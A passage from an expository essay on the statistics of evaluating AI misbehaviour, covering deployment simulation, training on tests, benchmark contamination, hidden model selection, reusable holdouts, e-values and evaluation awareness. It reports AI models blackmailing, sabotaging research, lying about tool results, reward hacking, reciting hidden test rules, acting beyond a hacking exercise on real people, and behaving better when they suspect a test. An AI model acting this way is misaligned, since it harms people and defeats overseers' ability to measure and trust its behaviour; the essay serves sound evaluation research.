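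The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A hierarchical model applies this advice more gradually, by pulling the estimate for a small group towards the rate of the larger group that contains it. The analyst still has to choose the groups.

Published cheating rates can differ greatly because researchers divide by different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of AI models on hacking exercises. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from Cybench, a set of such exercises, and another group found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all attempts were passes that involved cheating. Dividing by passes instead of all attempts therefore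 raises the rate by a factor of about 2.4. The rest of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1% must come from differences in the models, tasks or detection methods.

### Changing the mix

If the rates within groups are reliable, an evaluator can adjust the overall rate to match a different mix of uses. Let θ_g be the misbehaviour rate in group g and w_g the group's share of the reference population. The overall rate is

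θ = Σ w_g θ_g.

Suppose an AI model fails in 4% of coding tasks and 0.2% of chats. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 2.1%. If only 10% of real use is coding and the rest is chat, the failure rate in real use is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%. Both figures are correct for the mix of tasks they describe.

Reweighting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second AI model fails in 2% of coding tasks and 1% of chats. On the even mix, its failure rate is 1.5%, lower than the first model's 2.1%. When 90% of use is chat, its rate is 1.1%, higher than the first model's 0.58%. Customers who use the models differently therefore can't all rely on a single leaderboard average to identify the safer one.

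The adjustment also changes which measurements need to be precise. If each of the first model's rates came from 1,000 runs, the chat rate would be based on only two failures, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.72%. This uncertainty matters little for the even mix, but with 90% chat, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.42% to 1.05% even if the evaluator knew the coding rate exactly. Additional runs should therefore go mostly to chat.

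### Uses that the weights can't reach

If the evaluator never tested a group, there is no failure rate to reweight. Suppose 5% of real use consists of making payments on a user's behalf, which the test did not include, and the AI model fails in 0.58% of the rest. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.55%, if the model never fails with payments, to 5.55%, if it always does. To narrow this range, the evaluator has to test payments or assume that they resemble something already tested.

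Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same, which is not true when users look for ways to make the AI model fail. Suppose one chat in 1,000 comes from someone trying to make the model misbehave, and half of these attempts succeed. They raise the failure rate in chats from 0.2% to about 0.25%. If a successful trick spreads online and such attempts grow to 2% of chats, the rate becomes about 1.2%. The rate rises without any change to the model, because people ask it different things once they learn its weaknesses.

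When users are determined, the measured failure rate depends heavily on whether it counts messages or people. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the AI models under test. Only 2.8% of the messages broke the safeguards, but about 26% of the people succeeded at least once. The share of people is more relevant to a developer worried about a persistent attacker, although these were volunteers competing for prizes, and real attackers may be more or less skilled.

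AI models can affect one another's behaviour in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) arranged AI agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of agents have a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is 6.2%, and if half do, it is 23%. That share can't be fixed in advance because it grows as cheating spreads. The 256 agents also aren't independent trials, so the usual margin of error would be too small.

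### Drawing the situations from real use

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI, replaces written scenarios with a random sample of real conversations. The researchers give the new AI model a prefix, which is the part of a conversation up to and including a user message, and the model writes the next reply. The same grader measures misbehaviour in these replies and in real ones after release. Before finalising the grader's instructions, the researchers also have an automated auditor search the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

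The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

The sampling frame defines the reference population unusually clearly. It includes conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside software that calls the model directly. The population therefore leaves out conversations in products that other companies build on GPT-5.4.

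The evaluation measures faults per reply, so a long conversation counts for more than a short one. A low rate per reply can falsely reassure someone who has long conversations. If a fault occurs independently in 0.1% of replies, a conversation with 50 replies has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one.

### Checking against data that did not yet exist

Deployment simulation resembles a posterior predictive check, but it doesn't use the same data twice. Williams and colleagues compare their simulations with conversations that take place after release. Those conversations can't have influenced the forecast, as long as the researchers finalize it before they see them.

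OpenAI's team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team examined the outcomes.

Deployment simulation provides a single rate for each category, whereas a posterior predictive check provides a reference distribution. The researchers' scoring rule allows only for binomial variation in the count, which is tiny with so many conversations. The forecast for harassment was 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 63.4. In 700,000 replies, this would be about 255 cases against 444, a gap far too large to be chance. A strict goodness-of-fit test would reject many of the forecasts, so the researchers mostly report each error as a factor; the harassment forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7.

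### How good the forecasts were

For nine of the content categories, OpenAI already had a conventional test made of real prompts that had caused earlier AI models to misbehave. Over three releases, the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes 12 times (92%), and the conventional test did so 7 times (54%).

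Three of the conventional test's six errors were in the extremist content category. The test found no such content from any of the AI models, so it could not predict a change. Without that category, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the conventional test 7 times. The simulation still seems better, and one of its advantages is that it samples enough real conversations to observe a rare fault. However, the evidence comes from a few related cases.

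Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of these faults are about a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous AI model's rates.

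The researchers had chosen this "no change" assumption as their main baseline. They scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcomes, so a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the simulation was better). A few categories account for most of the result.

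| Fault (cases per 100,000 replies) | Simulation's forecast | Previous AI model's rate | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, but wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common. Frequent faults have the most influence on this score, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. Because the result depends on one category, it is weak evidence for or against the method.

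The simulation did better where behaviour changed more. It was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because developers most need a warning when behaviour is about to change. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, so a developer can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

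The simulation also scored better than the conventional test in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmed, because they had to correct an error in the conventional test's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Two sources of error

By having GPT-5.4 also answer prefixes from its own deployment, Williams and colleagues could split each forecast's error into two factors. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own. Then

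forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual].

The first factor is the prefix error, since only the source of the conversations differs. The second is the environment error, since only the surroundings differ. Because the factors multiply, an error in one can offset an opposite error in the other, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

In calculator hacking, the AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. No prefix error exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error in this category. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the real service's, and they have since corrected this.

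The mix of conversations may still be unstable, even though the prefix errors were smaller. Within a single AI model's deployment, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, and for a typical category they varied more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in the conversations may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the reference population has to be defined with a date. The researchers had sampled prefixes from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

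### Simulating the tools

Agents that work with software are harder to simulate. An agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files and send requests over a network, and the systems they act on have usually changed by the time of the simulation. Letting an unreleased AI model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The original session was useful partly because it recorded failures such as lost connections, which often lead to misbehaviour.

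To measure realism, they showed another AI model the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time with all four. If the endings were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

This is a two-sample test with an AI model as the classifier, so a pass depends on how much that classifier can detect. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. The two models presumably behave somewhat differently, yet the classifier could not tell which ending was real, which suggests that it misses some differences. Better evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in its real sessions and when it repeated them with simulated tools.

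### Tests that look like use

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so the researchers also measured how much the simulation resembled a test. They used GPT-5.2 to compare simulated conversations, real conversations and a range of conventional evaluations.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate AI model classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
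| The AI model's written reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| The AI model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a particular file. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, people were informally testing the AI model or asking for help with schoolwork.

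This is probably the strongest result in favour of the method, because the differences are large. A factor of 2.6 is small compared with the gap between 0.12% and 76%. The measures depend on recognisable clues or on reasoning the AI model writes down, so they would miss a suspicion it never expressed.

### Failures outside the sample

A sample of real conversations contains few rare events. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling dangerous situations and correcting for the oversampling, but this requires knowing which situations are dangerous.

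The search for unlisted faults has a similar threshold. The auditor would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and it is only one, fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kind of misbehaviour in the real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the auditor notices any fault that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and that there are at most ten new kinds. A fault just below the threshold would occur nearly 30 times per million replies.

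New capabilities are a more basic problem, and a larger sample of old conversations doesn't solve it. If the new AI model can control a user's computer and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests to do so. People also give more ambitious tasks to a more capable AI model. Williams and colleagues studied four closely related releases with similar uses, and they warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what an AI model can do.

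Each simulation also covers only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation came from the old AI model, so the simulation can't show how a conversation of 20 exchanges with the new one would have gone. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is some evidence that one reply is enough for most of the 20 categories, though perhaps not for faults that develop slowly. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1, although other errors could explain the difference.

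### Evaluators without access to the logs

Only the developer has the private conversations that serve as the sampling frame. To find out what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. For each of three AI models, Williams and colleagues generated new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

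Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two AI models would have the higher rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators usually can't read an AI model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't read it, the average error for the conduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

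An outsider could therefore use public conversations to learn roughly which faults are common and which are rare. These conversations are much less useful for deciding whether a new AI model is safer than the last one, because forecasts that are typically off by more than a factor of two can't reliably detect a 1.5-fold change. WildChat is also limited to ordinary chats with AI models from 2023 and 2024, and no comparable public collection has been shown to predict how often today's agents misbehave when they have access to files, networks and other tools.

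## What happens to the evidence when a system is revised until it passes?

Even an evaluation that covers the right situations can stop being good evidence once the developer acts on its results. When a chemist revises a statistical model in Box's loop, for example by replacing a straight line with a curve, the chemical reaction stays the same. But a developer who retrains an AI model after a failed evaluation changes the system that produces the data. The retrained model may have lost the fault, or it may only have stopped showing it in the situations tested.

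An AI model's test score can overstate its quality if the developer trains it on the test or close copies of it, tests many versions and keeps the best, or repeats the test until the result is favourable. The last two are also problems in ordinary statistics, where they resemble the double use of data in predictive checks. Training on the test is harder to correct for, because the score may no longer reflect the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

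### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that put an AI model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on transcripts that also gave ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

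But training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

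*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a more extreme version of this problem. AI models that had learned to misbehave from harmful training data were trained further on harmless data. Some passed ordinary safety evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful data.

A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses Bayes' theorem to explain why training on a test differs from selecting by it. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, passing multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, that ratio no longer applies, because it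 describes models not trained on the test. If a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

The 50% figure assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A commenter objected that the ideas' chances of success are probably correlated, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. If so, the number of models discarded before one passes is evidence about whether that one is aligned. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case, so if nobody counts the attempts, the model that passes has only about a 35% chance of being aligned.

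*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already overlap with many measures of alignment. Developers cannot keep all of these measures out of training, but the ones they hold back determine what they can still check afterwards.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers can also train on a test without meaning to, because published tests and discussions of them end up in the text that AI models learn from. This is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the programming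 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, with the official solutions and at least one of the original typing errors.

When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four. This correction penalises the model for some questions it could probably have solved unaided, but it also misses anything the model memorised and did not recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an audit in which the agent Kimi K3.1 stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. Kimi K3.1 kept following these rules after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

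Exact copies of test questions are easier to find in training data than examples that pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found such near copies for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

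They then trained an AI model on near copies of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half it had not seen. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, although the comparison for this benchmark was weak because the AI model scored close to chance on the related one. This suggests that setting aside a random half of a test, or keeping some questions private as METR does, gives only partial protection. The hidden half shares the style and tricks of the published half, so an AI model can learn those instead of the general skill.

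Alignment scenarios can leak into training data in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on AI models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the training data could not have included accounts of it. Newer models may have been trained on such accounts.

### The best of twenty versions

Choosing the version with the best score can produce a misleading result even if no version was exposed to the test beforehand. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an AI model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on a separate set of 200 prompts. Each version will fail ten times on average, but some will fail less often by chance. The lowest number of failures among the 20 will be 4.7 on average, which gives a measured failure rate of 2.4%, less than half the true rate.

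| Versions tested | Expected failure rate of the best | Chance that the best has four failures or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 93% |

If a developer tests only one version, four failures in 200 are significant evidence that its true failure rate is below 5% (p = 0.026). If the developer tests 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do this well. A customer who sees only the best score can't tell whether the developer tested one version or picked the best of 20.

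If the versions differ in their true rates, some of the winner's lead will be real. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true rates vary by the same amount, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The developer can check how much of the lead is real by testing the winner on 200 new prompts and reporting only that result.

Versions of one AI model also tend to fail on the same prompts, so luck matters less when they all take the same test. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Outsiders know neither the number of versions nor the correlation, so they instead calculated how many hidden versions there could be before a published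 lead stopped being significant. Of 394 leads between neighbouring AI models on one public leaderboard, 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden versions. Yang and Chen's method assumes that developers fixed the set of versions beforehand, so it gives no guarantee when they use the scores of early versions to design later ones, as they usually do.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

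*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented hidden selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

Two identical copies of one AI model were entered in the ranking to see how much luck could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

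Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped, and that any company could enter as many versions as it liked. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, since a company exploits noise when it publishes the best of many scores. Arena's objection is stronger against any claim about how much Meta gained, because Meta's private scores are unknown. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the count and the experiment don't depend on their motives.

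Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions. Readers could then correct for selection, although they would still need to know how similar the versions were.

### A holdout that can be reused

The safest remedy for selection is to use a new test for every decision, but making so many tests soon becomes expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a developer use one hidden test, or holdout, many times by limiting how much the developer learns about the hidden prompts.

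In an alignment evaluation, the algorithm needs a practice set that the developer can study freely, a hidden set, a threshold such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of B corrections. It does the following for each version of the system.

1. Calculate the failure rate on the practice set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus a little random noise, report the practice rate.
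3. Otherwise, report the hidden rate with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose a version fails on 1% of practice prompts. If it fails on 1.5% of hidden prompts, the developer sees only the 1%. If it fails on 9% of them, the developer sees the 9% with some noise added and uses up one correction. The noise hides the effect of any single prompt, so the developer can't gradually tailor the AI model to the hidden set.

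Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data in which no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst used an ordinary holdout of 10,000 records to choose 500 promising variables, and then used it again to measure the accuracy of a classifier built from them. The measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

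The guarantee covers m questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. If the hidden set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of m but much faster with B, so the developer can ask a great many questions as long as the practice set is rarely misleading.

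The method requires a very large hidden set. For 100 questions, ten corrections and answers within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the published formula gives about 55 million prompts. If the developer had fixed the 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would give about 1,700. The formula is very cautious. The experiment worked with 10,000 records and looser settings, but the proof did not cover those settings.

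Thresholdout also relies on the hidden prompts being a random sample from the situations that matter. In Anthropic's case, a hidden set of dilemmas similar to the practice set would probably also have shown misbehaviour falling to about 1%. The algorithm would then have confirmed that figure, and the developer would not have learned that behaviour in the wider audit had not improved.

### Testing until the result is favourable

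Even a developer with only one version can make a lucky pass more likely by running more tests, as in the earlier example of running five test suites and publishing only a clean one. Checking the results repeatedly as data come in has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good versions in ten equal batches and, after each batch, applies an ordinary significance test at the 5% level to all the data so far. The chance that at least one test wrongly finds a difference is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further batches.

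E-values, which Richter and colleagues used in their betting test, solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. The analyst can multiply e-values as results arrive, and the running product, called an e-process, is the bettor's wealth in that test. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the hypothesis is true, the product has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

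Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI model's failure rate is below 1%. The hypothesis to reject is that the rate is 1% or more. The product starts at 1, and the developer multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, after each failure. These are likelihood ratios that compare a failure rate of 0.2% with one of 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

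0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

and if the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. With no failures, the product reaches 20 after 373 runs. Each failure means about 200 more clean runs. An ordinary test with a fixed sample needs only 299 clean runs, but a developer who sees one failure can't simply extend it and keep the same guarantee.

Richter and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate of their betting test by comparing replies from an unaltered AI model with other replies from the same model. The test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time, even with repeated checks over 4,000 samples. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends e-processes to auditors who choose each new prompt based on earlier answers, as red teams do.

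The guarantee limits false alarms, but *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a valid e-process can have no power to detect anything if the analyst designs it badly. The evidence also applies only to the version tested. If a developer starts a new product of e-values for each of 20 unacceptable versions and releases the first version whose product reaches 20, the chance of a false pass can be as high as 64%. Raising the threshold to 400 would bring this back to 5%, but only if the developer counts every version.

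### The case for retraining

Despite these problems, a developer who finds a fault and doesn't fix it gains little from the evaluation. When the fault is narrow, such as a single trick that gets past an AI model's safeguards, the observed failures are most of the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on them.

The researchers looked for the cause of the model's behavior in the blackmail scenario. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test had the model act on its own through software tools. They concluded that the safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on habits from its earlier training on general text, including stories about badly behaved AI.

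Their best remedy was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI model gives careful advice. These conversations did not resemble the test, yet 3 million tokens of them produced the same improvement on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios as 85 million tokens of near copies of those scenarios. The resulting model also did better in a broad audit of its behaviour than the models trained on near copies. Because the researchers had compared many data sets by their scores on the scenarios, the best data set's score could be partly luck. The audit is better evidence that the retraining had corrected something more general.

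Anthropic now follows a similar procedure for other faults. Researchers propose a cause, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that also works on an evaluation unlike the training data, and apply it at full scale while watching for side effects. This is close to Box's loop, but it also requires the final check to differ in kind from the test that prompted the revision.

Once researchers use a new audit to choose the next training set, its score is subject to the same selection effect as the original test's, even if no transcript from the audit enters the training data. A developer that has only one unused evaluation should therefore save it for the version it intends to release, and decide beforehand which result would stop the release.

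## What can a test show about a system that recognises tests?

An evaluation can give a misleading result even if the developer keeps it out of training and saves it for the final version, because the AI model may recognise the evaluation and behave differently. Statistical methods for analysing test results usually assume that behaviour in the test arises in the same way as behaviour outside it. Posterior predictive checks can't reveal when this assumption fails, because they only simulate repeats of the same test.

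Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI model's ability or tendency to recognise tests. The term need not imply consciousness, and this section uses "suspects" in the same limited sense. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that a safety claim is in doubt whenever a model's behaviour depends on test-like features of the context, whatever the mechanism.

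### Two misbehaviour rates

Let θ_s be the misbehaviour rate when the AI model suspects a test and θ_u the rate when it does not. Let a be the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, and b the share of real runs in which it does. Then

rate in the test = aθ_s + (1 − a)θ_u

rate in use = bθ_s + (1 − b)θ_u.

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs and 5% of real ones, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. In real use the rate will be 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 4.8%, nearly 14 times the measured rate.

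More test runs do not help, because they only make the estimate of the failure rate in the test more precise. Three failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.87%, and 345 failures in 100,000 runs give 0.31% to 0.38%, but neither interval includes 4.8%.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the size of the error:

rate in use − rate in the test = (a − b)(θ_u − θ_s).

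In the example, the error is 0.9 × 4.9, or 4.4 percentage points. The error disappears if the AI model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. Developers can therefore try to make tests more realistic or to make the model's behaviour more consistent.

The evaluator can't detect the error from the counts, because if suspicion arises independently in each run, the mixture of two rates produces the same distribution of failures as a single rate of 0.35%. Vishwarupe and colleagues proved a related result for scores that average over test-like and ordinary contexts. On an even mix of the two, an AI model that always shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones has the same 50% average as one that shows it half the time in both.

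The same ambiguity affects comparisons between versions. Suppose an older AI model has the same two misbehaviour rates as the newer one but suspects only half of the test runs. Its measured rate is about 2.6%, so the newer model appears to have improved by a factor of seven, even though its behaviour in use may not have changed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive AI model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because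 of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation could produce a lower failure rate in the same kind of test.

### How often AI models recognise tests

The easiest sign to count is an AI model's statement that it may be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the role of research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures are minimums because they leave out any suspicion the models did not express.

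Researchers can also look in an AI model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Calculating the misbehaviour rate only from runs without signs of suspicion can still give the wrong answer if the AI model sometimes hides its suspicion. In 10,000 runs of the earlier example, the model would suspect nothing in 500 and misbehave in about 25 of those, giving the correct rate of 5%. But if it revealed its suspicion in only half of the other 9,500 runs, the evaluator would count 5,250 runs as unsuspicious and find about 30 failures, a rate of 0.57%. This is much closer to the misleading overall rate than to 5%.

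Recent AI models show more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports a score of 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of awareness than before, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the company supplementing fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use.

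The figures of 43% and 96% measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the AI model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's scale gives a score of 6 or above only to transcripts where internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. But as cheema points out, the system card gives almost no information about whether those choices made the results look better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator who wanted to correct the misbehaviour rate would still lack θ_s and θ_u.

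Anthropic judged that the full results of one test suite were not worth publishing and left them out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025). The suite used extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, and the model often said that it was in a test. Since the scenarios were many variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the test in variants where it did not say so.

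### Does recognition change behaviour?

Runs in which an AI model suspects a test may differ from other runs in many ways. A melodramatic scenario, for example, might both make the model suspicious and offer it a stronger temptation, so comparing the two groups of runs would mix the effect of suspicion with that of temptation. To separate them, researchers have to change the model's awareness of the test directly.

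In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied covert behaviour in AI models, such as hiding relevant information from a user. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, suppressing the models' reasoning about their situation increased covert behaviour, and introducing reasoning about being in an evaluation reduced it. This is direct evidence that awareness can lower a measured misbehaviour rate. The project's main result was that training against covert behaviour reduced it, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so awareness may account for part of the improvement.

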